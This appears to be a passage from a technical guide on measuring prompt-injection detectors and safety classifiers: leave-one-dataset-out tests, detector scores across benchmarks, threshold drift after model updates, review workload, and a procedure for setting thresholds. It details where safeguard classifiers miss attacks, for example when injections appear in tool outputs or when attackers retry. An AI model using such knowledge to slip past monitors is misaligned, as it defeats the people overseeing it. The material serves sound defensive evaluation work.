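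Prompts within a source can also be nearly identical. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) describes a released set of attacks whose prompts all make the same request and differ mainly in the string of characters at the end. A detector that recognises the request would catch them all, so the researchers built a replacement with 850 different requests.

The standard way to allow for correlation within groups is a clustered standard error, which *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends for tests of language models. But clustered standard errors tend to be too small when there are few groups. *GYROval* (2026) cites about 50 groups as the usual minimum, and few LODO studies have that many sources. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) favours a Bayesian model of the groups in such cases, though no model can provide information about untested sources.

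A comparison on 17 datasets can also easily miss a real difference. The network would have needed to win on 12 of the 15 datasets without a tie for the sign test to be significant. If it wins on 70% of all sources, it would reach 12 wins only 30% of the time. The results therefore don't show which classifier would do better on the next source.

### Classifiers that someone else has trained

A buyer can't remove a dataset from a finished classifier's training data, so the best alternative is to test the classifier on sources its developers didn't use. This requires knowing which sources they did use. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) tested 15 released injection detectors on BIPIA and on tool outputs from AgentDojo and τ-bench, two simulated environments for AI agents. The table shows the percentage of injections that five of these detectors each caught at a 1% false positive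 rate.

| Detector | BIPIA | AgentDojo | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 95.1 | 2.1 | 52.7 |
| Sheltron | 57.2 | 20.1 | 95.2 |
| Horizon-Labs | 37.7 | 82.2 | 100.0 |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 10.4 | 69.4 | 57.9 |
| Prismor | 4.0 | 72.2 | 15.2 |

Liu used Kendall's τ to measure how far the rankings agree. It is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. It was 0.01 between BIPIA and AgentDojo, 0.31 between BIPIA and τ-bench, and 0.28 between the two agent environments, AgentDojo and τ-bench. None of these values is significant, but with only 15 detectors τ would have to be nearly 0.4 to reach significance, so the values of 0.31 and 0.28 don't rule out moderate agreement.

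PIGuard's published training data explain its lead on BIPIA, because they contain 1,116 BIPIA inputs with the surrounding emails, tables or code. Liu tested only on attack strings from BIPIA's official test half, none of which appear in PIGuard's training data, and PIGuard still caught 95.1%. Even without duplicates, BIPIA was not a new source for PIGuard, because both halves use the same kinds of attack in the same kinds of text.

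PIGuard showed no such advantage when attacks it had trained on appeared in unfamiliar surroundings. Its training data included 53 of InjecAgent's 62 attacks as short prompts. When Liu placed all 62 in τ-bench's product names, PIGuard detected 52% of the outputs containing an attack it had trained on and 56% of those containing one it had not. Only nine attacks were new to PIGuard, so a small advantage could have gone undetected.

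The Horizon-Labs detector, which did best in both agent environments, was trained on injections planted in documents and tool outputs. Liu found none of the test attacks in its training data, but the search could detect only exact copies. Liu argues that a detector works when the form of the input resembles its training data. The evidence is consistent with this, but only two of the 15 detectors have enough public training data to check.

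### Predicting a classifier's errors and choosing a model

Two studies from October 2026 extend the method to other tasks. Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) work at Microsoft, where privacy rules can prevent anyone from reading the prompts a safety classifier has judged. In *CorrectGuard*, they trained or prompted other models to predict whether each of the classifier's decisions was correct, and tested these models by leaving out each of 13 datasets in turn. Their baseline treated every decision as correct. The table shows the results when GPT-5.4 made the predictions, given ten labelled examples.

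| Safety classifier | Accuracy of trusting every decision | Accuracy of GPT-5.4's predictions | Datasets improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 58% | 83% | 11 of 13 |
| Qwen3Guard | 68% | 79% | 6 of 13 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 69% | 83% | 9 of 13 |

For Qwen3Guard, the mean rises by 11 points although fewer than half of the datasets improve. When the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B predicts the errors of GPT-OSS-Safeguard, 9 of 13 datasets improve but the mean falls by about a point. As with the probe and the network, a few datasets determine the average.

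GPT-5.4 may also succeed by classifying the prompts itself. If it is the better safety classifier, it can mark the other classifier's decision as wrong whenever the two disagree. Its original training data may also have included some of the public datasets, in which case leaving them out of the ten examples doesn't make them new to the model. The same could be true of any classifier built on a large language model.

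The fine-tuned models in the study ranked decisions more reliably than they estimated the probability that each decision was correct. Even in the best case, the stated probability differed from the actual rate of correct decisions by about 20 percentage points on average. Faulkner and colleagues therefore recommend using the predictions to rank decisions for review, and warn against reading them as estimates of accuracy in use.

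Bhatti and Vaddina studied safety routing, in which a program chooses which of several language models should answer each request to minimize harmful responses. Researchers usually compare such a router with the best single model, and some use the test labels to pick that model. Bhatti and Vaddina measured the advantage of this hindsight on 393 requests in seven categories of harm. With random splits, a model chosen on the training data responded harmfully 0.3 to 3.0 percentage points more often than one chosen with hindsight, depending on the number of candidate models. When whole categories were left out of the training data, the difference was 4.5 to 11.3 points.

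The router also beat even the model chosen with hindsight, on average, when the splits were random. When categories were left out, it lost to that model and typically tied with the one chosen on training data, because it nearly always sent every request to a single model. The researchers note that a router may legitimately use what it learned about the categories in its training data if future requests will come from them.

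These results also depend on only a few groups. In a comparison of every pair of models, the gain from hindsight was 4.1 points larger when whole categories were left out than when the data were split at random. Removing the copyright category reduced this difference to 1.1 points. Only three of seven collections of safety data met the criterion that Bhatti and Vaddina had fixed in advance for a larger effect with groups left out. Still, the finding is a reason for caution when picking a safety classifier by its average on familiar datasets, since the best one there may not be the best on new ones.

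### Where left-out datasets differ from real use

Public datasets often resemble one another. AdvBench and HarmBench both consist of direct harmful requests, so leaving out one still leaves similar prompts in the training data. When Fomin left out both, accuracy on them fell from 71% to 45%. Fomin also found that 10.5% of prompts, all harmless, had an exact copy in another dataset. Fomin credits LODO with removing this leak, but when one dataset is left out, copies of its prompts in other datasets stay in the training data. Both kinds of similarity make a classifier look better than it would on a source unlike those it was trained on.

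LODO can also be too pessimistic. Leaving out Enron removed the main source of harmless emails from the training data, but a developer who expects emails would make sure to train on harmless ones. Before using a poor result to predict performance in deployment, the researcher should check whether the left-out dataset was the only source of a particular label for that kind of text.

Real traffic can differ from every dataset in the collection. In Liu's tests, a detector called ProtectAI v2 wrongly flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of business emails, but 30% of harmless tool outputs in AgentDojo and 67% in τ-bench. Holding out collections of ordinary prose one at a time would not have revealed this, no matter how many were used, but testing a few hundred harmless inputs from the intended product would have. False positive rates correlated fairly well between the two agent environments (τ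 = 0.67), so testing on similar inputs can be useful even if they don't come from the product itself.

Finally, the attacks in a left-out dataset are fixed, whereas real attackers can change theirs after every failure. Fomin and Liu both acknowledge that their tests don't measure resistance to attackers who adapt. Even an attacker who doesn't adapt has a 92% chance of getting at least one attack through in 50 independent attempts against a classifier that catches 95% of attacks.

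## Setting thresholds and estimating error rates for a deployment

A company that installs a safety classifier has to choose a threshold. The threshold and the detection and false positive rates it produces are together called the classifier's operating point. A high AUC means that some threshold separates harmful from harmless prompts fairly well, but it doesn't show that the company has found that threshold or that the threshold will still work next month.

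### When the scores move and the ranking doesn't

Suppose a classifier's scores for harmless and harmful prompts follow bell curves with means of 0 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 2.33 then flags 1% of the harmless prompts and 75% of the harmful ones. The table shows how these rates change if every score shifts by the same amount and the company keeps its threshold.

| Change in every score | AUC | False positive rate | Detection rate |
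|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.98 | 0.04% | 37% |
| none | 0.98 | 1% | 75% |
| +1 | 0.98 | 9% | 95% |

AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it stays the same. The company could have had the result in the last row at any time by lowering its threshold, so that result doesn't show that the detector improved.

Scores can move like this when a developer updates the language model that a classifier is built on. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured the effect on linear probes, the kind of classifier Fomin tested. They trained each probe on 4,000 prompts, half of them harmful, and set a threshold that flagged 1% of a separate set of harmless prompts. Then they replaced the language model with a related public release and left the probe and threshold unchanged. They tested 16 updates this way, two of them on a second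 dataset as well, for 18 tests in all. For each test, they split the harmless prompts 1,000 times, using one part to set the threshold and the other to measure the result.

The table shows five of the tests. The ratio is the false positive rate after the update divided by the rate before it, averaged over the splits.

| Update | AUC before and after | Ratio of false positive rates | Detection rate before and after |
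|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base to instruct (Aegis 2.0) | 0.917, 0.911 | 17.4 | 39.6%, 79.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B, base to instruct | 0.920, 0.921 | 6.8 | 41.3%, 68.1% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct to Llama-3.1 | 0.981, 0.981 | 2.3 | 77.3%, 83.9% |
| Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini | 0.978, 0.977 | 1.2 | 73.2%, 74.1% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.978, 0.973 | 0.06 | 73.8%, 36.5% |

In the first row, the false positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. Across all 18 tests, the rate at least doubled in ten, fell by more than half in one, and stayed between those limits in seven. AUC never changed by more than 0.0058. A company checking for an AUC drop of at least 0.05, or an AUC below 0.70, would have found nothing wrong in any of the 18 tests.

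It is less clear how often ordinary upgrades cause this. Eight of the ten large rises come from the first nine tests, most of which replaced a base model with its instruction-tuned version and gave both models raw text. Few companies would make that change to a model that a working classifier relies on. The other nine tests are closer to normal upgrades, and Shire and Kim chose them by a rule fixed in advance. Three of them went outside the limits, and in two of those three the prompt format changed along with the model. All the models are small, with at most nine billion parameters.

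Further training of the same model can also shift the scores. After 25 training steps on general instructions, the false positive rate of a probe on Mistral-7B was off target by a factor of about 1.6, averaged over the model's layers. After 25 steps on safety data, the factor was about 10. Each figure comes from a single training run.

Resetting the threshold after the model update restored the false positive rate. Shire and Kim scored 1,000 stored harmless prompts with the updated model and chose the threshold that flagged 1% of them. This required no new labels. In the nine tests for which they report the resulting false positive rate on other harmless prompts, it was 0.98 to 1.02 times the target.

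The detection rate did not recover in two tests. After the Mistral update in the first row it was 35.1%, down from 39.6% before the update, and on the second dataset it was 62.6%, down from 71.3%. In the other seven tests it stayed close to the old rate or rose above it. The jump to 79.1% therefore came from flagging more prompts of every kind.

The stored prompts are also good for detecting when an update has changed the false positive rate. For many layers of each model, Shire and Kim counted how many of these prompts the old threshold flagged before and after each update. Checking whether this count had doubled or halved detected 94% of the cases in which the false positive rate on other prompts had doubled or halved, and gave no alarm in 89% of the remaining cases. The rule based on AUC detected only 2% of the cases in which the rate had doubled or halved.

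### One threshold on different kinds of harmless text

Even if the model stays the same, a threshold that flags 1% of one set of harmless prompts may flag far more of another. *Beyond AUROC* uses "calibration transfer" to mean a threshold's ability to keep its false positive rate on new harmless data, and warns that tidy instruction datasets can differ a lot from what real users type. Fomin's probe, for example, had a far higher false positive rate on the left-out Enron emails than on other harmless text.

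The threshold with the best F1 also varied widely between Fomin's left-out datasets, from 0.01 to 0.73. Part of that range is due to F1 itself. One of the datasets with a best threshold of 0.01 is 95% harmful, so flagging nearly everything in it gives a high F1.

A model update can also raise a probe's false positive rate more on harmless lookalikes than on ordinary prompts. After the update from Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini, the probe's rate rose by about a fifth on ordinary harmless prompts but more than doubled on the harmless lookalikes in XSTest. A company that had checked only ordinary prompts would have missed the larger increase.

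Goehausen and Sousa test for such differences by choosing one threshold for all their data, then calculating the threshold each source would have needed for the same false positive rate. They report the spread of these thresholds. Each source's false positive rate at the common threshold is more useful, because a small difference in threshold changes that rate a lot if many harmless prompts score between the two thresholds.

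A threshold set on past data can fail when the normal data changes. Islam and Miranskyy set thresholds using only the earlier part of each series of cloud measurements and tested the detectors on the later part. Their measure gives 100 to a perfect detector, 0 to one that never raises an alarm, and a negative score to one whose false alarms outweigh its detections. On one application, four neural networks scored between −3,235 and −8,292, while Isolation Forest scored 47. They found that on some applications the normal data had drifted from the training data, so the networks' error stayed high even when nothing was wrong.

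### Comparing classifiers at the same false positive rate

A developer can use a general language model as a safety classifier by asking it whether each prompt is safe. Fomin tried four versions of this request with Llama-3.1-8B on 10,054 prompts that were either harmless or contained hidden instructions (indirect injections).

| Wording of the request | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
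| Plain request | 11.0% | 1.4% |
| Names indirect injection | 23.5% | 0.5% |
| Gives three examples | 46.0% | 3.5% |
| Casts the model as a security analyst | 93.0% | 18.9% |

Every row uses the same model, so a paper that reports "Llama as a judge" with one wording shows little about what the model can do. Naming the attack gives better results than the plain request on both rates. The other differences between wordings involve a trade-off between the two rates. The security analyst wording catches the most attacks but also flags 91% of the harmless emails in one dataset, which makes it useless for a company that handles emails.

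Each wording gives only a yes or a no, so a developer can't adjust its false positive rate with a threshold. The developer can still compare two wordings with a third by choosing between the two at random for each prompt. Using the analyst wording for 16% of prompts and the wording that names the attack for the rest would give a false positive rate of 3.5% and a detection rate of about 35%. The wording with three examples detects 46% of attacks at the same false positive rate, so it is better than the mixture.

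These rates also depend on the prompts. On Fomin's full collection, the plain request had a false positive rate of 4.4% instead of 1.4%, and it detected 7.1% of indirect injections instead of 11.0%.

When a classifier produces scores, the researcher can set its threshold to match another classifier's false positive rate. The next table compares the detection rates, in percent, of Fomin's probe and Prompt Guard 2, a classifier from Meta that wrongly flagged 0.4% of harmless prompts.

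| Type of attack | Prompt Guard 2 (0.4% false positives) | Probe, default threshold (6.8%) | Probe, matched threshold (0.4%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct harmful requests | 36.7 | 69.7 | 45.8 |
| Jailbreaks | 48.5 | 71.2 | 20.4 |
| Indirect injections | 37.3 | 66.7 | 20.5 |
| Password extraction | 100.0 | 79.2 | 11.5 |

The probe seems better on three of the four types with its default threshold, but Prompt Guard is better on three of the four when false positive rates are matched. At matched rates, the probe does not lead Prompt Guard on indirect injections, although Fomin writes that it leads all its rivals there.

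The result changes again at a higher false-positive rate. When the probe and Llama Guard each flag 3.0% of harmless prompts, the probe detects 60.4% of indirect injections and Llama Guard 27.4%, but Llama Guard detects 97.4% of direct harmful requests and the probe 63.9%. Researchers should therefore compare classifiers at the false-positive rate the user can accept, measured on harmless prompts like the user's own. Fomin matched the classifiers' average false-positive rates across several harmless datasets, so their rates on any one dataset may still differ.

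### From rates to workload

Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, of which one in 10,000 is harmful. That makes 100 harmful requests and 999,900 harmless ones. A classifier with a detection rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 3% catches 90 of the harmful requests and flags about 30,000 harmless ones, so only about one flag in 334 is correct.

The table shows the effect of lower false positive rates, assuming that the detection rate stays at 90% and that a person needs one minute to review each flag. In practice, raising the threshold would also lower the detection rate.

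| False positive rate | Harmless requests flagged per day | Share of flags that are correct | Hours of review per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 29,997 | 0.3% | 501 |
| 1% | 9,999 | 0.9% | 168 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 8% | 18 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 47% | 3 |

At 3%, the service would need about 63 people reviewing flags for eight hours a day. Goehausen and Sousa aim for 1% because operators report that, above roughly that rate, users start to ignore or bypass a detector. Even 1% would be far too high for a service like this one if people had to review every flag.

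If the classifier blocks requests automatically, nobody has to review them, but users will have some harmless requests refused. At a false positive rate of 3%, someone who sends 20 harmless requests a day has a 46% chance of at least one refusal that day, if the errors are independent. At a rate of 0.1%, the chance is 2%.

Computer security teams have worked under these conditions for years. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026), a paper on the rules that trigger security alerts, cites measurements by Yang and colleagues at a centre that received 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day. Only 0.01% of the alerts, about two to 13 a day, were for successful attacks. Another 27% were for failed attempts, and 49% correctly matched activity that turned out to have a business reason. Many of the unwanted alerts were therefore not detection errors, so a more accurate detector would not have removed them. A safety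 classifier may produce similar alerts when a security company's staff legitimately ask about malware.

### How many labelled items a low rate requires

If a classifier raises no false alarms on 3,000 independent harmless prompts, its false positive rate is below about 0.1% with 95% confidence. A classifier with a rate of exactly 0.1% would have about a 5% chance (0.999^3000) of making no errors on all 3,000. In general, if there are no errors in n items, the upper limit is about 3/n. One false alarm among the 3,000 raises the limit to 0.16%, and ten raise it to 0.57%.

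Prompts from real traffic are often not independent. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) points out that traffic includes long conversations and sudden spikes. If the 3,000 prompts came from 300 conversations, and the classifier flagged either all or none of the prompts in each conversation, the sample would count as only 300 independent items and the limit would be 1%. Taking one prompt from each conversation avoids most of this problem.

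Choosing the threshold also takes more data than one might expect. With 1,000 harmless prompts, the threshold for a 1% false positive rate is at about the tenth-highest score, and the true rate could easily be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.7%. With 5,000 prompts, the range is about 0.7% to 1.3%. Shire and Kim cite a method by Tong and colleagues that limits the false positive rate with high probability. With 1,000 independent prompts, it sets the threshold at the fifth-highest score, which keeps the true rate at or below 1% with at least 95% confidence.

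Estimating the detection rate is much harder when harmful requests are rare. About 140 harmful requests are enough to estimate a detection rate of 90% to within five points. But if only one request in 10,000 is harmful, a random sample would need about 1.4 million requests to include that many.

Labelling only the flagged requests doesn't solve this, because the missed harmful requests are among the unflagged ones. In the example above, the classifier passed about 970,000 requests, ten of them harmful. Labelling a random 3,000 of those would probably find no harmful requests, which would suggest only that their share is probably below 0.1%. That still allows up to 970 missed requests a day, so the sample can't rule out a detection rate as low as 90 out of 1,060, or 8%.

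A company therefore has to collect harmful prompts from other sources, such as user reports, past incidents and people it pays to attack the system. The detection rate measured on these prompts applies to similar attacks. Labelling extra requests with scores just below the threshold also helps, but it won't reveal attacks that the classifier scores as clearly harmless.

### Shifts in share, content and policy

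Test data can differ from a company's traffic in the share of harmful items, their content, or the policy that defines harm, and each difference needs a different remedy.

| What differs | Can the company reuse its old labels? |
|---|---|
| Share of harmful items | Yes, by giving harmful and harmless items new weights |
| Content | Only if the new traffic is a different mix of kinds it has already labelled |
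| Policy | Only for items that both policies treat alike |

If only the share of harmful prompts changes, the company can put the new share into the precision formula. It also needs to correct the probabilities the classifier gives. For example, a classifier trained on data that were half harmful might give a prompt a 90% probability of being harmful, which means odds of 9 to 1. If one prompt in 10,000 is harmful in actual traffic, the company should divide these odds by 9,999, which gives a probability of about 0.09%.

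The new share is harder to find. If the company knows the detection rate d and the false positive rate f, it can estimate the share as (fraction of all requests flagged − f)/(d − f). This works when harm is common, but when harm is rare, a small error in f can make the estimate far too high or too low. In the example with a million requests, the classifier flags 3.009% of them. If the company believed that f was 2.9% instead of 3%, it would estimate the share at 0.125%, more than 12 times the true share.

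A threshold set on unlabelled traffic is also sensitive to the share of requests that are harmful. Shire and Kim tried keeping the fraction of flagged traffic constant after a model update. This worked well when 1% of requests were harmful both before and after the update. When the share rose to 5%, the false positive rate fell to between 12% and 31% of its target, and on Aegis 2.0 the detection rate fell to between 20% and 23%. A classifier limited to flagging about 1.4% of traffic can't catch most of the harmful requests if they make up 5% of it.

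New kinds of attack or harmless text can change both error rates. If the company has already measured the detector's error rate on each kind of text, it can reweight those rates to match the new mix. Suppose the detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless chat messages and 30% of harmless tool outputs. If tool outputs grow from a tenth of harmless traffic to half, the overall false positive rate rises from 3.9% to 15.5%, and the company can calculate this without labelling anything. But if it has never tested the detector on tool outputs, or if the tool outputs themselves have changed, it needs new labels.

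When a clinic decides that its chatbot may no longer discuss diagnoses, some prompts change from harmless to harmful, and no set of weights can correct the old labels. Prompts about parking or opening hours remain harmless, but someone has to review the medical ones. Moving the threshold may not help either. If the classifier scores questions about diagnoses lower than wellness questions that the clinic still allows, any threshold that blocks the diagnosis questions also blocks those wellness questions. In that case, the clinic needs to retrain the classifier or use one that can follow a written policy.

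A rise in the number of flags could come from any of these shifts or from a model update. The company can distinguish a model update from the other causes by scoring the stored prompts again, because neither the prompts nor their labels have changed. If the scores are the same as before, the company should label a sample of the new flags.

### A procedure for setting and checking a threshold

1. **Write down the policy and the limits.** Decide what counts as harmful, how many flags a day the reviewers can handle, and how many harmless requests the company is willing to block. Convert these numbers to a false positive rate.
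2. **Sample local traffic.** Take requests at random from several weeks, one per conversation. Divide them by setting, such as language, product, and whether the text comes from a person or a tool. Take extra requests from small settings and correct for this with weights when calculating overall rates.
3. **Label the sample.** Have people apply the written policy without seeing the classifier's decision, and have two people label some of the same items. *Persona Guardrail* (2026), which describes a system for protecting AI agents, warns that the share of requests a classifier blocks is not an error rate, and that error rates need known labels or independent judgments. If privacy rules prevent anyone from reading the traffic, use prompts from volunteers or staff. The correctness predictions that Faulkner and colleagues tested are no substitute. With the best predictor for each classifier,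 the company could keep 37.5% to 52% of decisions, and 15% of those would still be wrong.
4. **Set the threshold on one part of the harmless items.** Use the fifth-highest score in 1,000 if the false positive rate must not exceed 1%. Keep the other part for measuring the rate that results.
5. **Measure detection separately.** Use harmful prompts collected from incidents, reports and deliberate attacks, and report the detection rate for each source. If two classifiers are under consideration, compare them at the same false positive rate.
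6. **Report each setting and the worst one.** Give the number of items and an interval for each. The worst result is partly bad luck when there are many settings. If 20 settings have 300 harmless items each and a true false positive rate of 1%, the worst will typically show six or seven false alarms, a rate of 2% or more. Test the worst setting again on new items before giving it a threshold of its own.
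7. **Check again after every change.** Keep the labelled prompts themselves, not only their scores, and run them after each update to the model, the prompt format or the classifier. Label a small new sample at regular intervals as well, because stored prompts can't reveal a change in traffic. Track the share of flags in each category of harm, since a shift in one category may not show in the overall scores. When the policy changes, relabel the affected items before measuring anything.
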